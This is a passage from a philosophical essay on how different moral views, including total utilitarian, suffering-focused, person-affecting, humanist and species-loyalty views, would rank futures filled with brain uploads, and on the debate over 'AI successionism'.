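She can be much less confident that uploads are conscious and still prefer B. If uploads certainly have a welfare of 1 when conscious and 0 when not, a 5% chance that they are conscious gives B an expected total of 500 billion, the same as A. At 6%, B's expected total is higher, so she should replace ten billion flourishing people with machines that probably feel nothing. Most people would refuse, which suggests that they don't want to maximise expected total welfare.

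People with suffering-focused views think preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Suppose the welfare scores in the example break down as follows:

- Each person in A has 55 units of happiness and 5 of suffering.
- Each upload in B has 3 units of happiness and 2 of suffering.
- Each upload in C has 51 units of happiness and 1 of suffering.

A negative utilitarian, who wants only to minimise suffering, would like an empty universe best and would prefer A to both emulation futures. B contains 400 times as much suffering as A, and C contains 200 times as much, even though each upload suffers less than each biological person.

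A milder view leads to a less extreme ranking. If suffering counts twice as much as happiness, a person in A scores 45 and an upload in C scores 49, so their scores hardly change. An upload in B scores −1 instead of 1. The verdict on the subsistence economy therefore depends most on how one weighs suffering, because its inhabitants' happiness barely exceeds their suffering.

As Bostrom acknowledged, calling extinction a catastrophe assumes that life is no worse than non-existence. If uploads' lives were worse than non-existence, switching off every computer in B would benefit them, though one would still want to ask them first.

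### The people alive now

The table leaves out the eight billion people alive today. Suppose they live comfortably in B with a welfare of 50 each, either on their investments or as well-treated uploads. They raise the total by 400 billion, to 10.4 trillion. If instead they all die when the uploads take over, the total is 10 trillion. A total utilitarian regrets their deaths, but they reduce the total by less than 4%, and B is still 20 times better than A.

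Someone who cares only about people alive now would reach a different verdict. If those people live comfortably in B, she has little to object to and no reason to prefer C. If they die, she would consider either future a disaster, however happy the uploads in C are.

The person-affecting view in *Astronomical Waste* covers people who will exist as well as people who exist now, but Bostrom thinks we can rarely make particular future people better or worse off. Almost anything we do that affects the distant future also changes who is born, because it changes which sperm fertilises which egg. Different futures therefore contain different people, so nobody in a worse future would have been better off in a better one.

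This reasoning is less convincing for uploads. A company could start the same saved file in B or in C. If both runs would be the same person, an upload in B can complain that she would have been 49 points better off in C. So a person-affecting view might give future uploads a stronger claim to a good life than future biological children have, at least if the uploads have already been scanned and the only open question is what kind of world they will run in.

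In 2002, Bostrom left open whether a desirable future must include as many of the people then alive as possible. If it must, a long delay would be an existential disaster. In 2003, he thought that if nobody then alive would live long enough to benefit from settling space, a person-affecting utilitarian should treat sudden extinction as a very large disaster, but one roughly comparable to poverty and disease. Extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the world's six billion people.

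But Bostrom doubts that anyone should put the chance of some present people surviving that long below 1%, since forecasts about technology are so often wrong. Those people might live for billions of subjective years with much greater mental abilities. If the value of a longer life doesn't level off, even a small chance of this is worth an enormous amount to present people. On this view, avoiding extinction isn't enough, since "it is crucial that extant people be saved".

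The choice of values greatly affects how fast emulation should be developed. Bostrom says that for a total utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. At that rate, a total utilitarian should accept a ten-year delay if it cuts the risk by even one in a hundred million.

A person-affecting utilitarian would require a much larger reduction in risk to accept a delay. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so a ten-year delay means that about 600 million people, or 7.5% of everyone alive, would die before they could upload. If uploading would save everyone else, and each person stands to gain equally, she should accept the delay only if it cuts the risk by more than about 7.5 percentage points.

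She would also have to believe that people survive being uploaded. If the scan kills her and creates somebody else with her memories, early emulation may make her family rich, but it won't save her. A total utilitarian can mostly ignore this question, because the copy's welfare counts whoever the copy is.

### Humanity as a shared project

Bostrom's 2013 paper quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks our concern for the future should rest on a commitment to humanity's future as "a vast project, or network of overlapping projects". These projects include the search for knowledge, the arts, efforts to make society more just, and the hope that our grandchildren will have children and grandchildren of their own to care about. Adams also values continuity. He thinks the shape of history matters in addition to how well people are doing at each moment, much as the shape of a person's life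 matters to her.

Uploads could carry on many of these projects. An uploaded mathematician could finish a proof she began in her biological body, and an uploaded violinist could go on teaching her pupils. If everybody uploaded voluntarily and then resumed their old arguments about justice, Adams's project would have changed a great deal but not ended.

Suppose that machines built from scratch kill everyone and fill C with ten trillion happy minds who know nothing about us. The total is still 500 trillion, so a total utilitarian would consider this a very good result. Someone who values continuity would see human history ending and an unrelated history beginning. She might prefer A to this version of C, but prefer C to A if the uploads were our descendants and knew it.

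B is harder to judge by Adams's standard. Its uploads remember human lives, so it has continuity at first. But if competition removes music, parenting and philosophy because nobody will pay for them, most of the projects stop.

Some projects might stop straight away if all ten trillion uploads were copies of the same thousand people. Adams's project includes particular cultural traditions in all their diversity, and people today speak around 7,000 languages. A thousand highly productive people couldn't carry on all of those languages, and they would probably come from a few rich countries. Scanning a few ordinary people from every culture would cost very little compared with running ten trillion uploads, but employers would have no reason to do it.

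Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *Should The Future Be Human?* suggests similar tests for AI successors. He would be more willing to accept them if they were clearly separate individuals and had art, philosophy and curiosity. He thinks some curiosity would come with almost any goal, since even a machine that only wanted to make paperclips would study physics. Music might not, because it may be an accidental result of how human brains work. Faithful uploads should still have music, since they copy the brain that produces it. It is less clear that ten billion copies of one person would count as separate individuals. They would become less alike as they had different experiences, unless their employers restarted them every morning.

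### Loyalty to the species

In his essay "The Human Prejudice", the philosopher Bernard Williams defends a different humanist idea, that it can be right to give human beings special consideration simply because they are human. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) explains the essay's argument and defends it against critics.

Critics call this attitude speciesism and compare it to racism. They say we should care about features such as consciousness, rationality and the ability to act morally, whoever has them. Williams asks why those features matter. If they matter because we value them, then being human matters for the same reason, and neither side has a deeper justification. If critics say it is simply better for the universe to contain rational beings, they are assuming a cosmic point of view, which Williams doesn't believe exists. He thinks humans can be more important to us without being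 the most important things in the universe.

Williams then imagines that aliens who are cleverer and better than us arrive and conclude that the universe would be better off without our prejudices, or without us. He suspects that people who care only about consciousness and rationality would have to help the aliens. Anyone who resisted would be acting out of loyalty to our species, much as people defend their culture against a more powerful one. Williams admits that people have done terrible things out of group loyalty, but he thinks loyalty to our species makes sense and that we already live by it.

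An emulation future could create a very similar choice without any aliens. Suppose uploads who are wiser and kinder than biological humans need the Earth for computers. A total utilitarian would probably give it to them. Someone loyal to *Homo sapiens* could refuse even if she agreed that the uploads were conscious and were wiser and happier than her.

*Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes on the essay, questions whether loyalty can justify so much. People need to know which loyalties are acceptable, and Williams seems to think loyalty to the species needs no justification. Our relationships with other humans might justify it, but people would also have relationships with uploads. A woman whose husband had uploaded might reasonably feel more loyalty to him than to a biological stranger.

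In one of Williams's examples, we are told that a human is trapped in a burning building, and that alone is enough to start a rescue. Suppose instead that the building is a data centre running a thousand uploads with no backups. Some people would send in the firefighters at once, while others would first ask whether anyone was really inside. Their reactions are probably a better guide to whether their loyalty extends to uploads than any definition of a species.

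Two critics Grau discusses accept that humans might have to be replaced or removed. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu thinks we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line, though he says self-interest could still justify resisting. Peter Singer says that if a fair and well-informed judge found no other way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should reject our tribal instinct and accept our own removal. He thinks it far-fetched that a judge would find this.

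Savulescu also argues that species membership is arbitrary. He asks us to suppose that half of all people turned out to be made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't mind much, so he thinks species can't be what we care about. Grau answers that this only rules out the biologist's idea of a species, because we would still count our silicon neighbours as human in the everyday sense.

If Grau is right, loyalty to humanity might cover some uploads. But the silicon people in the example have grown up, gone to school and grown old alongside everyone else without anybody noticing a difference. Slow uploads with robot bodies and families might qualify, while an upload who ran a thousand times too fast for us to talk to and had ten billion copies would be much harder to see as one of us. Loyalty to *Homo sapiens* as a biological species excludes all uploads, even those most like us.

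### Transformed humans or successors?

The debate over whether uploads would continue humanity or replace it is partly a response to real plans. According to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded. In 2017 he wrote that we could either fade away after creating digital intelligence or "figure out what a successful merge looks like". Altman sees merging as a way to avoid being replaced, but the article argues that merging would also replace us, because uploaded humans would be a new species, "digital posthumans".

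The article's reason is that uploads would have no bodies, would never age, and could share memories and personality traits until they merged into a single hive mind. The first two differences are real, but uploads would not necessarily form a hive mind. A faithful emulation would store its memories in much the same tangled way as a brain, and Hanson thinks even copies of the same person might find it hard to merge what they had learned. Early uploads would probably be separate people who had disputes over money.

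The Nation raises a better objection about who will get to upload. It expects the very rich to keep the technology for themselves. If ten thousand billionaires uploaded and everyone else was left to die, even people who felt no loyalty to the species and accepted uploads as human could call it a disaster.

Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, describes an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitated over whether he would prefer the human race to endure. When pressed, he said it should, but then said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. These answers are consistent if people who have changed everything about themselves are still the human race. Torres compares Thiel's wish for radical transformation with the aims of twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to change which groups made up the species.

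By October 2026, journalists were writing about "AI successionism". In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) quotes a Vox definition of successionists as people who think AI is our rightful heir and that we should hand over the world to it, even if we go extinct. Torres complains that the term hides a larger group who reject this view. They want posthumans to be transformed human beings rather than alien machines, and hope that AI will help them upload their own minds. Torres thinks both groups are pro-extinctionist, since both want posthumans to take over from our biological species.

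Torres is right that a biological humanist has reason to oppose both groups, but the difference between them matters to almost everyone else. Someone with a person-affecting view could be very happy if everyone alive today uploaded and survived, and someone who valued Adams's shared project might be too, but both would be horrified if machines with no human past killed everyone. A term that covers both futures is useful only to people whose main concern is the survival of *Homo sapiens*.

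Hanson goes further than most defenders of uploading by counting AIs that learn our culture as our descendants. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he uses "descendant" in a general Darwinian sense, for later things that inherit features from earlier ones, through DNA or otherwise, and tend to pass them on. He thinks the descendants most worth indulging inherit more from us, need our support, do little harm to our other descendants and are likely to spread widely.

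Uploads would do even better than other AI on the first test, because they would inherit memories and personalities as well as culture. They would fail the third if they took biological humans' land. Hanson also notes that evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants, but this doesn't show that we ought to. A commenter on his post replies that people rarely care about descendants as such, but rather about humanity and particular people they know. This gives someone more reason to welcome an upload of their sister than an unfamiliar machine that inherited the same culture.

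### Choosing without knowing which view is right

Someone unsure which of these views is correct could try to average them. Suppose she gives total utilitarianism and a person-affecting view equal weight. On total utilitarianism, B is 2% as good as the best future. On the person-affecting view, B is 100% as good if everyone now alive does as well in it as they could in any future. The average is 51%, which is neither a clear success nor a catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives moral uncertainty as another reason not to treat the future's value as all or nothing.

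However, the result depends on scoring each view as a percentage of its own best outcome. If she instead adds up welfare in the same units for both views, the total utilitarian's trillions outweigh everything else, and she in effect chooses as a total utilitarian would. Philosophers disagree about how to make such comparisons. Uncertainty about how much weight to give suffering adds another difficulty. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, considers uncertainty between totalism, which weighs good and bad equally, and asymmetric views, which weigh them differently. In the earlier example, counting suffering double changed B's total from 10 trillion to −10 trillion.

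In his 2013 paper, Bostrom suggests a different response to moral uncertainty. He says we may be badly confused about what is valuable, and perhaps can't yet imagine the best outcomes. He therefore thinks it very important to preserve, and ideally improve, our ability to recognise value and steer towards it. He recommends making sure that there will be a future humanity with great powers and a tendency to use them wisely.

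An emulation society could be good at noticing and correcting its own mistakes. Its members could spend thousands of subjective years on moral philosophy, and an archive of unedited scans would let them ask people from before the transition whether anything important had been lost. If so, they could restart some of those people. They could also store human DNA and bring back *Homo sapiens* if they later decided its extinction had been a mistake.

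But people would have to want to use these options, and they are least likely to want to in the worst futures. A selfish upload who rules the world won't consult the archive, and workers whose employers have edited out their interest in music may not see why anyone would want it back.

Suppose half of all emulation futures are good, with a value of 10, and half are bad, with a value of −8. The expected value is 1. If people could recognise every bad future and bring it up to 0, the expected value would rise to 5. But if the people in charge of most bad futures didn't want to change course, and only one bad future in twenty was brought up to 0, having the option to change course would raise the expected value to just 1.2.

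Creating ten trillion people also rules out some choices permanently. A society like A can still become B or C if it keeps up its research. Once B exists, returning to A means killing the uploads, pausing them, or waiting for them to die or stop voluntarily, which might never happen. Even improving B into C could require limits on copying that most of B's inhabitants would see as an attack on their families.

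This is a good reason to create uploads slowly, starting with a few thousand from many different cultures, and to wait before letting them multiply. Waiting preserves humanity's options, but people who die in the meantime lose theirs. If humanity deliberated for a century, almost everyone now alive would die before it decided.
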